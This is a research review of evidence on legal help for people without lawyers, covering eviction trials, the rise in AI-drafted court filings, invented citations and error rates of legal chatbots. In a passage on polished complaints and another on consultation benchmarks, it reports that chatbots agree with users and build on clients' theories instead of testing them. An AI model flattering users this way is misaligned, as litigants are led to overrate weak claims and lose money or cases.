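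The largest trial of legal help for tenants facing eviction took place in Memphis, Tennessee, where 91% of landlords and 5% of tenants have lawyers. Caspi and Rafkin (2024), in *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, randomly offered free lawyers to 307 tenants and compared them with 833 who got only a little information about their rights. They explain in a podcast interview, Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases*, that they wanted to avoid judging lawyers by the people who "raise their hand" for help. In the comparison group, 61% of tenants had an eviction judgment against them within 180 days. Having a lawyer cut that by 22.5 percentage points. It also reduced the average sum that courts ordered tenants to pay from $2,311 to about $1,100.

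Most of this benefit depended on money. For the first ten months of the trial, a public fund paid overdue rent, and the lawyers helped their clients get it. After the fund closed in January 2023, the lawyers' reduction in judgments at 180 days shrank from about 37 points to 8, which was too small to distinguish from zero (the plausible range ran from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 5). The lawyers could still delay a quick eviction. But rent money alone does not seem to explain the earlier success, since Caspi and Rafkin cite other research in which rental assistance without lawyers had only small effects on evictions. Tenants apparently needed both the money and someone to get it to the landlord in time.

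Tenants valued the lawyers far more than these results suggest. After the fund had closed, Caspi and Rafkin asked applicants to choose between a lawyer and various sums of cash, with real money at stake. On average, applicants wanted $691 to give up the lawyer, about twice what a lawyer cost, and 42% preferred the lawyer to $1,000. They were only slightly too optimistic about what lawyers achieve. Asked why they wanted a lawyer, 63% said a lawyer would reduce stress, and only 39% said a lawyer could fight the eviction in court. Less stress is a real benefit, but it means people can be very satisfied with legal help that does little for their case. Users' satisfaction with chatbots is therefore weak evidence that chatbots help them win.

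### What happens when people get only information

In the summer of 2018, Daniel Bernal, then a law student at Stanford, watched an Arizona tenant try to stop an eviction. Her air conditioner had broken in the desert heat, nobody had fixed it, and a leak from it had caused mould in the flat. She had told the landlord and stopped paying rent. The judge was at first inclined to hold a trial, but the landlord's lawyer argued that she had not followed the steps in the statute and could not raise the repairs in this case anyway. She told the judge that she had videos, but she lost the case and her home, and owed $2,000. Bernal writes in his account, published by Stanford Law School, that Arizona law does let tenants raise such claims when a landlord sues for rent. The tenant did not know enough to correct the lawyer on this point.

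Bernal wanted to know whether better information would help people like her. His team designed letters to tenants with a link to a website. To develop both, they held a design workshop, watched evicted tenants use the materials and tested three prototypes online. Lawyers from two legal aid organisations helped write the website's logic, and the team translated everything into Spanish. Tenants could use the site to look up their case, sign up for text reminders, find out which defences applied to them and automatically fill in an answer or a counterclaim. The site was in effect a guided interview, and offered much of what a tenant might now want from a chatbot.

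*Eviction by Design* (Bernal, 2019) reports a randomised trial that Bernal ran with Andy Yuan in one Arizona court. They found no evidence that the letters improved attendance or case results, and tenants who got them were significantly more likely to owe their landlords more money. A 2025 paper, apparently on the same trial, reached a similar conclusion and found harm in two groups. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, which campaigns for free lawyers, summarises the results in *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025). Hispanic tenants who got the letters were more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order that lets officers remove a tenant. Tenants of corporate landlords who got them were less likely to have their case dismissed, were more likely to face a writ, and were liable for more rent.

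Without the materials, both groups did better than other tenants. Tenants of corporate landlords were 5 percentage points more likely to have their cases dismissed, and 6.2 points more likely to get a dismissal through an out-of-court settlement. The researchers think that many corporate landlords file for eviction mainly to collect rent, and drop the case when the tenant pays. Hispanic tenants also had more dismissals and fewer writs, perhaps because more of them responded by paying or settling. The website told tenants that they could resist, and some may have done enough to annoy the landlord but not enough to win. The landlord may then have retaliated by pressing for removal.

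Retaliation by landlords is a plausible explanation but unproven, because court records do not show why a landlord acted. The result could also be chance, since researchers who look at enough groups of tenants will find some that did worse by chance. Another possibility is that tenants who spent two weeks preparing a defence instead of negotiating owed more by the time of the hearing and had less to offer. If either retaliation or delay was the cause, the tenants' mistake was to begin a defence that they could not carry through. Even an accurate list of defences can lead someone to make that mistake.

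The trial is a serious problem for the idea that accurate information is enough, but a chatbot differs in some ways from the letters and website it tested. Bernal's team sent the letters to tenants who had not asked for them, and any who ignored the link would have diluted the website's effect. People who open a chatbot already want help. They can also go back to it after the landlord replies and ask whether they should settle, though the advice they get then may not be good.

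A trial in Washington State had more success with a simpler message. von Geldern (2026), in *From Policy to Practice*, sent randomly chosen tenants a postcard encouraging them to attend their hearing. Attendance rose significantly, and slightly more tenants went through the eligibility check for a free lawyer, which state law promises to tenants with low incomes. Case outcomes may have improved a little, but the change was not statistically significant. The postcard did not have to teach tenants the law, because those who came to court had a chance of getting a lawyer. In Arizona, tenants who followed the website's advice would usually have had to argue the case themselves.

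von Geldern also used a language model to extract data from the documents of 8,234 eviction cases in Pierce County, Washington, and found that tenants who responded in writing or came to a hearing had much better results. It would be natural to conclude that getting more tenants to respond would save many homes. The postcard trial suggests a smaller benefit. Tenants who come without prompting probably include many who have a good defence or some money to offer, and those who come because of a postcard may have neither.

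Courts could also improve the papers that tenants receive. In three months of cases from Pima County, Bernal found that tenants who got a complaint on the court's own form were 16% more likely to attend court than those who got one designed by the landlord. Because Bernal compared existing records, other differences between the cases might explain the gap, although the analysis adjusted for the tenant's ethnicity, the distance to court and whether the landlord had a lawyer. After landlords lobbied against a plan to require plain forms, however, Arizona's legislature barred courts from imposing one.

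Other trials should help explain why tenants do not go to court. *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court* describes a Philadelphia experiment that separates tenants who do not know about their court date from those who know but doubt that going will help. A reminder can help the first group but will not do much for the second. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, have registered another trial with tenants in Los Angeles.

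### Specialists without law degrees

Lawyers' experience of similar cases may matter more than their legal training. In *Legal Advocacy* (1998), Herbert Kritzer compared lawyers with other advocates in four settings in Wisconsin, including unemployment appeals and disputes over disability benefits, and concluded that formal legal training mattered less than experience of the particular kind of hearing. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared solicitors in England and Wales with advisers from non-profit agencies doing the same kinds of legal aid work. The advisers generally did better work, though they spent longer on it, and specialisation predicted quality better than professional status did.

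Neither study randomly assigned clients to advisers, so the clients may have differed. Still, the results offer some hope that people without law degrees can do legal work well, though less hope for a tenant with a chatbot. Kritzer's advocates had learned from repeated cases what persuaded a particular tribunal, while most tenants are new to eviction court and have to get it right the first time. The landlord's side often has this experience too. Three law firms handle almost 65% of the evictions in Pima County, according to Bernal, and a lawyer there would typically charge a flat $125 per eviction. A chatbot may be able to explain more law than any of these lawyers could, and still be unable to tell a tenant how they usually respond to a counterclaim.

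### Five causes of loss

People without lawyers lose winnable cases in five main ways. They fail to respond, make procedural mistakes, miss a defence, bring weak evidence or choose a poor strategy. None of the studies reviewed here measures how many cases are lost in each way, and a case can involve several. The Arizona tenant with the broken air conditioner, for example, could not prove she had given proper notice, did not know how to draft a counterclaim and could not answer the landlord's lawyer.

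**Failure to respond** is the most visible reason people without lawyers lose. Only 22% of the tenants in one of Bernal's Arizona studies came to court. LAist's *Got An Eviction Notice* reports that thousands of California tenants lose their homes every year because they never file the first answer. The problem extends beyond tenants and beyond America. *Litigants in Person* (Moorhead and Sefton, 2005) found that many people without lawyers in English and Welsh courts took little or no part in their own cases. Some people fail to respond because of misunderstandings that information could correct. Bernal describes tenants who believe the landlord will drop the case if they move out, when they usually lose automatically and end up with an eviction on their record. But the Arizona letters did not raise attendance, and someone who owes the rent and has no defence may have a good reason to stay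 at home.

Information looks most promising for preventing **procedural slips**, because the steps are usually fixed and can be written down. During the pandemic, Arizona tenants could delay removal only if they told the landlord in writing about their hardship, asked for a payment plan and proved that they had applied for rental aid. In a survey that Bernal cites, almost 90% of tenants had told their landlord about a qualifying problem, but only half had asked for a payment plan and just 28% had sent a letter. Most of them had grounds for protection but had not done the paperwork. A chatbot given the rule could have written the letter in a minute, and the tenant could have checked it against the three requirements.

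However, lists do not include every step. Fleming-Klink, McCabe and Rosen (2023) found that the unwritten rules of eviction court, including how attendance works, confused tenants, and that judges applied the rules inconsistently. Trinder and colleagues (2014), in *Litigants in person in private family law cases*, studied about 150 cases in England and Wales and found that few people could handle every part of a case competently. Many were also dealing with problems such as illness, addiction or domestic violence, which may make even a correct list hard to follow.

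**Missed defences** are probably common, but they are hard to count. Bernal cites a study of 40,000 evictions in which tenants argued only 80 times that they had withheld rent because the home was unfit to live in. Nobody knows how many of the others could have argued it, but 80 is very few given how many tenants live in poor housing. A legal aid lawyer told the Arizona Daily Star that courts often treat a tenant's failure to contradict the landlord as an admission. Software can easily list the possible defences, as the Arizona website did. It is harder to tell whether the tenant's facts meet the conditions for a defence, such as having given notice in the right form before withholding rent.

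**Weak evidence** is often a problem before the tenant asks for help. A chatbot can usefully tell a tenant to print photographs and bring repair requests, but if the tenant only complained by phone, there may be no record to bring. The same lawyer told the Arizona Daily Star that tenants without lawyers present facts that have no bearing on the case. Good preparation could reduce this, but it helps less once the hearing starts. If a landlord repeats what a neighbour said, which is hearsay, the tenant has to object on the spot. A judge told the newspaper that judges cannot advise a tenant to object.

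**Poor strategy** is the hardest cause of losing to fix with information. General information about rights may push people to fight when they would do better to pay or settle, as seems to have happened in Arizona. Yet strategy decides many cases. In the Massachusetts Housing Court, the parties settled the vast majority of cases by agreement, usually under pressure from the housing specialist. A tenant can check the dates and sums in such an agreement, but can't tell whether the deal is good without knowing what other tenants have got from that landlord.

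Many other tenants lose without making any mistake. They owe rent they cannot pay and have no legal defence. After the Memphis rent fund closed, even a free lawyer could do little more for these tenants than get them a few extra weeks.

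## Court results since litigants began using chatbots

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get a complaint drafted in minutes. If people without lawyers lose mainly because they cannot produce the right papers, they should be losing less often by now. The US federal courts have the most complete records for checking this. They are a hard test because they charge $405 to file a case and expect the complaint to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. However, state and local courts handle over 90% of American civil cases.

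### More people are suing without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases going back to the 2005 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was 11.4% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, then rose to 14.5% the next year and 16.8% the year after. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to about 41,500. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not become rarer, which suggests that many of the additional people without lawyers would otherwise not have sued at all.

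Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases. The number of plaintiffs without lawyers roughly doubled, from about 19,700 a year to 39,200, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell from about 4,650 to 3,900. Tenants facing eviction claims and people sued by debt collectors are defendants, so the federal figures provide little evidence about whether chatbots get people like the Tulare tenant to respond.

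Shah and Levy expected chatbots to matter most in cases where the main task is writing a document. They ranked 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT, then split the list into two halves with about the same number of cases in each. The half with more self-representation, which they call simple, includes civil rights, foreclosure and job discrimination. The complex half includes patents, product liability and insurance. Self-representation rose sharply in the simple half and barely changed in the complex one. The labels are rough because they reflect how often people used to represent themselves, not how hard the law is, but the pattern holds when Shah and Levy split the list at other points.

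The complex half also contains the work that most resembles oversight. In 30% of its cases, compared with 6% in the simple half, someone asks a federal judge to review or correct what another body has done, such as refusing a disability benefit. These plaintiffs have to find a legal mistake in an existing record rather than tell a story from scratch. Chatbots do not seem to have led many more people to try this without a lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers in Social Security appeals fell from an average of 6.4% to 4.0% in 2025. This does not prove that a layperson with a chatbot cannot find an official's mistake, since fewer people need to try when representatives with legally capped fees handle most Social Security claims.

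Vermont's federal court is an exception. People without lawyers used to file about 45 cases a year there, but in the 2024 fiscal year they filed more than 1,100. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants who wanted the court to order the immigration agency to decide their long-delayed applications, such as those for green cards. Online groups had shared instructions for filing these cases with AI. A Reddit user who wrote one popular guide had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a draft, but added, "I knew just AI wasn't enough, and I know nothing about law." The guide's next step was to pay a lawyer $150 on the freelance site Fiverr to review the draft.

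These applicants had two advantages over someone appealing a refusal of benefits. They could identify the agency's error by checking a calendar, and those who followed the guide had a lawyer check the part they could not judge. Shah and Levy do not report how the Vermont cases ended, so we cannot tell whether the $150 was well spent.

### How the cases ended

Many recent cases are still open, and those that have finished are disproportionately short. To compare old and new cases fairly, Shah and Levy counted only cases that ended within 180 days of filing, and only where at least 180 days had passed since filing. The table shows how these cases ended for people without lawyers.

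| Result within 180 days | Before chatbots | Since chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A dismissal is usually a failure for the plaintiff, though it often means that the judge found a legal or procedural defect and never decided who was right about the facts. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%, which Shah and Levy describe as broadly stable. Georgetown Law's critical reply, *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, argues that the fall in losses and the rise in settlements deserved more attention. That may be true, but a rise in dismissals offset half of the fall in losses. The 180-day limit also leaves out slower cases, probably including most that go to trial.

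The percentages hardly changed, but the number of settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. A hopeful reading is that more than 500 extra people each quarter got something from an opponent, and that some of them would never have sued without a chatbot. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard by a court has some value even for people who lose.

But dismissals also rose, from about 1,200 a quarter to over 2,500. There were roughly two and a half extra dismissals for every extra settlement. On a gloomier reading, AI has mostly helped more people bring cases that fail, without changing the failure rate, and those cases took up the time of both sides.

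We also don't know whether the settlements were good ones. A plaintiff who accepts $500 for a claim worth $20,000 counts the same as one who gets a fair amount. Some dismissals may be successes for the plaintiff. If the immigration agency decides an application because the applicant sued, the court may then dismiss the case because it has nothing left to order.

A stable failure rate can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people used to sue alone and 80% of them failed. With chatbots, only 75% of these people fail, but chatbots also attract 1,000 new plaintiffs with weaker claims, and 85% of them fail. The overall rate is still 80%. It would also be 80% if chatbots improved nobody's chances and the newcomers' claims were as strong as everyone else's. Shah and Levy expected cheaper filing to bring in weaker cases, but found little sign of it in the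 results. Either the newcomers' cases are about as strong as the old ones, or AI is making up for their weakness.

Cases now have more docket entries, which are the lines in a court's log that record each motion, reply, order or hearing. In cases with an unrepresented party, the average number of entries in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3 by the spring of 2025. It also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5. In the complex half of cases, the average for people without lawyers stayed at about 19. Because the log includes what the judge and the opponent do, we cannot say how much of the increase came from the litigants themselves. The extra activity did not end cases sooner or produce many more wins.

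*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on. This does not necessarily help the litigant, because a clear complaint can also make it easier to see that there is no valid claim.

### How many litigants use AI

Court records do not show who used a chatbot, so researchers have to guess from the text. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI writing. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged rose to 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

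The 18% figure covers complaints by lawyers as well as by people without lawyers, but it is often misread as the share of litigants without lawyers who use AI. The sample probably includes too many complaints by lawyers, because it comes from an archive that attorneys, journalists and researchers fill as they download documents. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* gives the figure directly after the rise in lawsuits without lawyers and does not mention there that it covers both groups. Georgetown Law's reply mistakenly treats all 1,600 complaints as self-represented. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the share among them is higher than 18%.

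A November 2026 study of state courts suggests that it is much higher. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes how researchers at HAI and Stanford's RegLab examined complaints from four state courts. They first showed that AI detectors can be very unreliable on legal writing, which is full of stock phrases. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California.

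To choose the settings for their measure, the researchers needed documents that AI had certainly helped to write, so they used court filings in which judges had found invented cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that there were nearly 1,000 of these. The researchers then estimated how many complaints looked more like these filings than like ones from before ChatGPT. By this measure, AI had helped to write more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures leave out debt collection cases.

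Among Santa Clara complaints by people without lawyers, the share with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, Focal News reports. The share for lawyers' complaints was about a third. The method could miss some careful AI users, because they may write differently from the people who filed invented cases without checking the AI's work. The 72% figure would then be too low.

The Stanford figures cover drafting, not who won. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who did not work on the study, told Focal News that the use of AI does not indicate a document's quality. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, thought AI could improve complaints by people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge, but worried that it could also produce an unsound argument without inventing any cases.

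### Polished complaints that fail more often

If AI drafting makes a case stronger, complaints written with AI should do better than other complaints from the same years. Cohen-Sasson tested this on 12,842 federal complaints that people without lawyers filed from fiscal year 2018 to 2025. They came from civil rights cases and a mixed category of claims under other federal statutes, where self-representation had grown most.

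Cohen-Sasson built a detector from three features that earlier research had linked to AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on each feature and flagged those whose average rank was in roughly the top quarter. Some people wrote like this before chatbots existed, so the useful figure is the increase in the flagged share. After ChatGPT's release, that share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on a court's standard form, which leaves less room for AI prose. The flagged share also rose in step with the number of ChatGPT users, though it would have correlated with many other things that grew over those three years.

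The flagged complaints looked more professional. The typical one had 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in unflagged complaints from the same period. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the two sides had set out their dispute (48% compared with 39%).

These comparisons use only 406 flagged complaints and 1,911 others, far fewer than 12,842, because they cover only freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release in cases that had already ended. The sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap in dismissals, but too small to compare wins. Among cases with a clear judgment for one side, the plaintiff won about 3 of 47 flagged cases and 28 of 333 others.

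Cohen-Sasson's result fits quite well with the stable percentages in Shah and Levy. Flagged complaints made up about 18% of the finished cases. If their dismissal rate is 7.5 points higher than that of the rest, they raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 points, which would be hard to see in national figures.

Cohen-Sasson suggests three reasons why polished complaints might fail more often. A chatbot can add citations and formal language more easily than the specific facts that make a claim plausible to a federal judge. Easy drafting may also attract people with weaker claims. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, who may then overrate their chances, as Dela Torre seems to have done after asking ChatGPT about her settlement. Inexperience could also play a part, since the plaintiff's name was new to the sample in 79% of the flagged cases, compared with 70% of the others.

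The detector may also have flagged the people who checked the AI's work least. It would probably have missed someone who rewrote the AI's draft in their own words or only used a chatbot to look up a rule. Judging by the Stanford figures, many of the unflagged complaints from 2025 probably also had some help from AI. The gap might therefore partly reflect a difference between people who filed what the chatbot gave them and people who worked on it. That would be an encouraging sign that laypeople can improve on an AI's draft, but Cohen-Sasson's data cannot separate this explanation from the others.

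### What else could have changed

Neither study shows, or claims to show, that AI caused the rise in filings or any change in results. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so the only comparison is with earlier years, which differed in other ways too.

The economy is one possible explanation for the rise in filings by people without lawyers. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, notes that consumer debt and defaults have been rising, and that federal filings by people without lawyers also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. Georgetown Law's reply adds that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. Those lawsuits would produce more defendants without lawyers, but in the federal courts their number fell. Filings have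 also grown much more this time, to about 79% above their old average.

The reply's point about politics is stronger. In 2025 the federal government dropped or scaled back many consumer protection cases and froze new civil rights litigation, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. This could explain some of the jump in 2025, but not the rise from 11.4% to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before the new administration took office.

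Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by using prisoners as a comparison group. A new filing fee or a courthouse backlog would affect everyone, including prisoners, but most prisoners presumably cannot use ChatGPT. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases by 2025, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. Prisoners are not an ideal comparison, because over 90% of them already had no lawyer, so that share could hardly rise. They are also less exposed to a bad economy. But Zhang and colleagues also found no rise in small claims in California, where the claim is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. A bad economy should have increased small claims, whereas a chatbot makes little difference when there is so little to write.

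AI is therefore a likely cause of much of the rise in filings. Its effect on case results is far less certain, because the people who sue without a lawyer now differ from those who did in 2019. Measuring that effect would require randomly assigning AI help to some litigants, as earlier researchers did with lawyers and letters.

### Invented cases as a sign of unchecked work

Unlike most legal errors, a citation to a nonexistent case is easy for outsiders to spot. If one reaches a judge, whoever filed the document either skipped the easiest check, searching for the case's name, or did not know how to do it. Invented cases are therefore a useful sign that nobody checked a draft properly, although they often do not decide the result, as in the Al-Hamim appeal in Colorado.

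Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has kept a database since April 2025 of cases in which courts dealt with AI-generated errors. By early April 2026 it contained more than 1,200 cases, about 800 of them from American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Charlotin said the rate was still increasing, and that ten cases from ten courts had recently arrived on a single day.

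The database includes lawyers as well as litigants in person. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs over AI errors, possibly a record. Stanford HAI notes that district attorneys and even judges have been responsible for fake citations. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that lawyers keep submitting them despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Lawyers know how to look up a case, so a lack of legal knowledge cannot fully explain these errors. Some evidently trusted the draft or were in a hurry, and the same may be true of a tenant with a deadline.

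The database does not show how often people file unchecked AI text, or whether lawyers check better than laypeople, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. Suppose courts catch 300 litigants and 100 lawyers. If the litigants filed 30,000 AI-assisted documents and the lawyers 10,000, the rate is 1% for both groups. If the litigants filed only 5,000 and the lawyers 50,000, the rates are 6% and 0.2%, a thirtyfold difference.

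The counts of invented cases also depend on who checks for them. A company's lawyers will probably look up every case that an unrepresented opponent cites, while two people without lawyers may not check each other's papers. A busy judge can miss an invented case in an unopposed claim. As judges learn to look for invented cases, they will find more of them, even if people are checking their drafts better than before.

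Fines are an even less complete record for litigants in person, since courts often only warn them. TechRound reports that at least 24 such litigants have had to pay since the second half of 2023. One of them, a plaintiff in Illinois, was fined $1,500 in March 2026 for complaints that cited fabricated cases.

Other programs can catch some of these errors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that AI models are getting better at checking citations, though they still make mistakes. It also finds that free and cheap models are probably not inventing fewer cases in legal work, which is a problem for the people most likely to rely on them.

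### What courts expect of litigants who use AI

American courts generally let people without lawyers use AI but hold them responsible for what they file. Thomson Reuters Institute's *When courts meet GenAI* (2026) describes courts that want to help people use AI responsibly without endorsing any product. Litigants may use AI to understand their options, organise information and draft documents, but they must verify its output and consult the court's official rules. The Seventh Circuit took the same position in a warning in January 2026.

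Some judges also want to know when someone has used AI. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires people who used AI to prepare a document to say so on its first page, while New York's state courts discourage such rules, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. A person who moves from one courthouse to another, or gets a different judge, may face a different rule. A judge who sees a disclosure knows to be careful, but disclosing AI use doesn't help the litigant find a mistake.

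Judges and defence lawyers are doing much of the checking. Several courts have complained that verifying these filings takes up their time and distracts them from the case, Bloomberg Government reports. These checks give the litigant some extra oversight, but only after filing, when they may already have lost money or credibility because of a mistake. The opponent's lawyer also has no reason to point out a good argument that the AI left out.

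Courts can expect more of lawyers than of litigants in person. *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (Reason, July 2026) reported that even a paralegal's check of the citations was not enough. A litigant in person has to do the same job with less training than the paralegal. Most could look up whether each case exists. Reading a real case and deciding whether it supports the argument is much harder, and a litigant who gets that wrong may have followed the court's instruction to verify as well as they could.

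## How often legal AI is wrong and whether laypeople notice

Courts that tell litigants to verify a chatbot's work assume that litigants can find its mistakes. The result of the earlier formula depends on *e*, the share of AI drafts with a consequential error, and *d*, the share of those drafts in which the layperson catches the error. Researchers have often measured how well AI answers legal questions, mostly ones that lawyers prepared, but very few have measured how often laypeople catch the wrong answers.

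### How often recent models get the law wrong

The best-known error rates come from models that few people still use. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave false answers to 58% of questions about federal court cases and Llama 2 to 88%. Newer models do much better, though the size of the improvement depends on the test.

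*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 86.9% and GPT-5.4 got 85.9%. These models were wrong on between one question in ten and one in seven, even though the right answer was among the options. The models also wrote their own answers to 737 other questions, and the same three scored only about 0.45 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well their answers matched a reference answer. A good answer can differ from the reference, so this score doesn't show what share of the answers were wrong. But a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction gets a written answer, so the multiple-choice scores probably overstate how often the chatbot would be right.

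*Legal Research Bench* (2026) is much stricter. It gives AI agents long research tasks and passes an answer only if it meets every criterion. On average, models passed 44.2% of the tasks in health law but only 14.9% in family law, where many people have no lawyer. They passed 20.4% of the tasks that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, and 29.9% of the rest. An answer can fail by missing one minor point, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often answers contain consequential errors.

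Error rates also depend on the choice of questions. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law, centred on a reform that limited judges' discretion over whether to make people carry out a contract. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with high confidence in 31.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0%, and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in 6.7%. Meta AI often applied the rule from before the reform, and its average confidence was 9.1 out of 10. Cases about settled law would probably have produced fewer mistakes.

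The British consumer group Which? used questions closer to those ordinary people ask. In 2025 it put 40 consumer questions, some of them legal, to six AI tools, and its experts graded the answers. Scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%, according to TechRound. These scores combine accuracy with clarity and usefulness, and also cover health and travel, so they are not a legal error rate either.

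We therefore don't know how often a chatbot misleads a layperson about the law. The error rate is plausibly around 10% for clear questions with standard answers, and higher for questions about recent changes or conflicting rules. Companies have released better models since these tests, so people who use them should get fewer wrong answers.

### Which mistakes a layperson could see

Invented cases are fairly easy to check, but it is harder to tell when a real case does not support the argument. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking an AI research tool made for lawyers whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case for one side that does not support it. The defender found the problem by reading the case, but a layperson could read the same case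 and miss it.

Sometimes the AI states the wrong rule. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of legal errors by AI agents, gives examples that appear to come from Chinese law. An agent might say that people have two years to bring a general civil claim when they have three, or that a defendant has 30 days to respond when the limit is 15. The second mistake is more dangerous, because a defendant who believes it may lose by default. A layperson who thinks to check can catch such errors by looking up the deadline on an official page, but they might find an outdated page that repeats the error, like the one that still listed a five-day deadline for Californian tenants to answer.

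A rule can also be right in one place and wrong in another. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) works through a question from a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating. The bad answer gives one deadline as if it applied everywhere. A good answer explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of the notice and the court. Refusing to answer avoids the false deadline but gives the tenant no help. The example is an illustration, so it does not show how often chatbots make this mistake. But a tenant who doesn't know that housing law varies by location has no reason to suspect the bad answer.

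The same work covers questions with a false premise, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage (she was in the majority). It cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who documented similar failures in research tools for lawyers. Laypeople may be especially likely to trigger such failures, because they often start with a mistaken idea of the law.

The hardest mistake to notice is a correct rule applied to incomplete facts. The Tulare tenant can use the dangerous state of the home as a defence only if the landlord's notice was for unpaid rent. If the tenant describes the broken heater but doesn't mention the notice, a chatbot may recommend a defence that isn't available, in an answer that could be entirely correct for another tenant.

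Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks miss this problem because lawyers write the questions. The lawyers have already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order, which is a large part of their job. People without lawyers do this badly. Lou and Shin cite a survey in which federal judges and court clerks complained of missing information and of important facts buried in long stories, and an experiment in which laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated the laypeople's claims lower overall.

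To test how messy questions affect models, Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant descriptions of scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. The test was small and the models were already old, and better ones may cope well with typing errors. But even a perfect model cannot use a fact the user leaves out unless it prompts the user for it.

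Some models ask clients poor questions. *PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 low-scoring answers to requests for legal help. GPT-5.2's follow-up questions tended to drift from the key facts, and Gemini 3.0's had little legal basis when the evidence was complex. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in longer consultations, describes models that treat the client's account as established fact and ask questions that support the client's theory instead of testing it. When clients say little, models may make up the missing details. In one example, a model treats a dispute over a bonus as a claim for unpaid wages, so all its advice on procedure applies to the wrong claim. The client in such a case would see a thorough memo that supported their view.

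### Who asks chatbots for legal help

The survey by JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab is the best evidence on who relies on these answers. Of the 3,287 people surveyed in the UK, 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those had used a chatbot for help. Among people with a dispute, use was highest at ages 18 to 24, at 26%, and fell to 10% at ages 55 to 64. Chatbot users were also more likely to be male and to have a job, so the people who most need free legal help may not be the ones getting it from AI.

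Seventy-seven of the users shared conversations. Many had asked direct questions about their rights, such as those on tenancy deposits, refunds and unfair dismissal. Others had pasted in a letter and asked for a better version, or had the chatbot write one. One person, contacted by a bailiff about council tax on a home they had left months earlier, asked for a script to read out on the phone.

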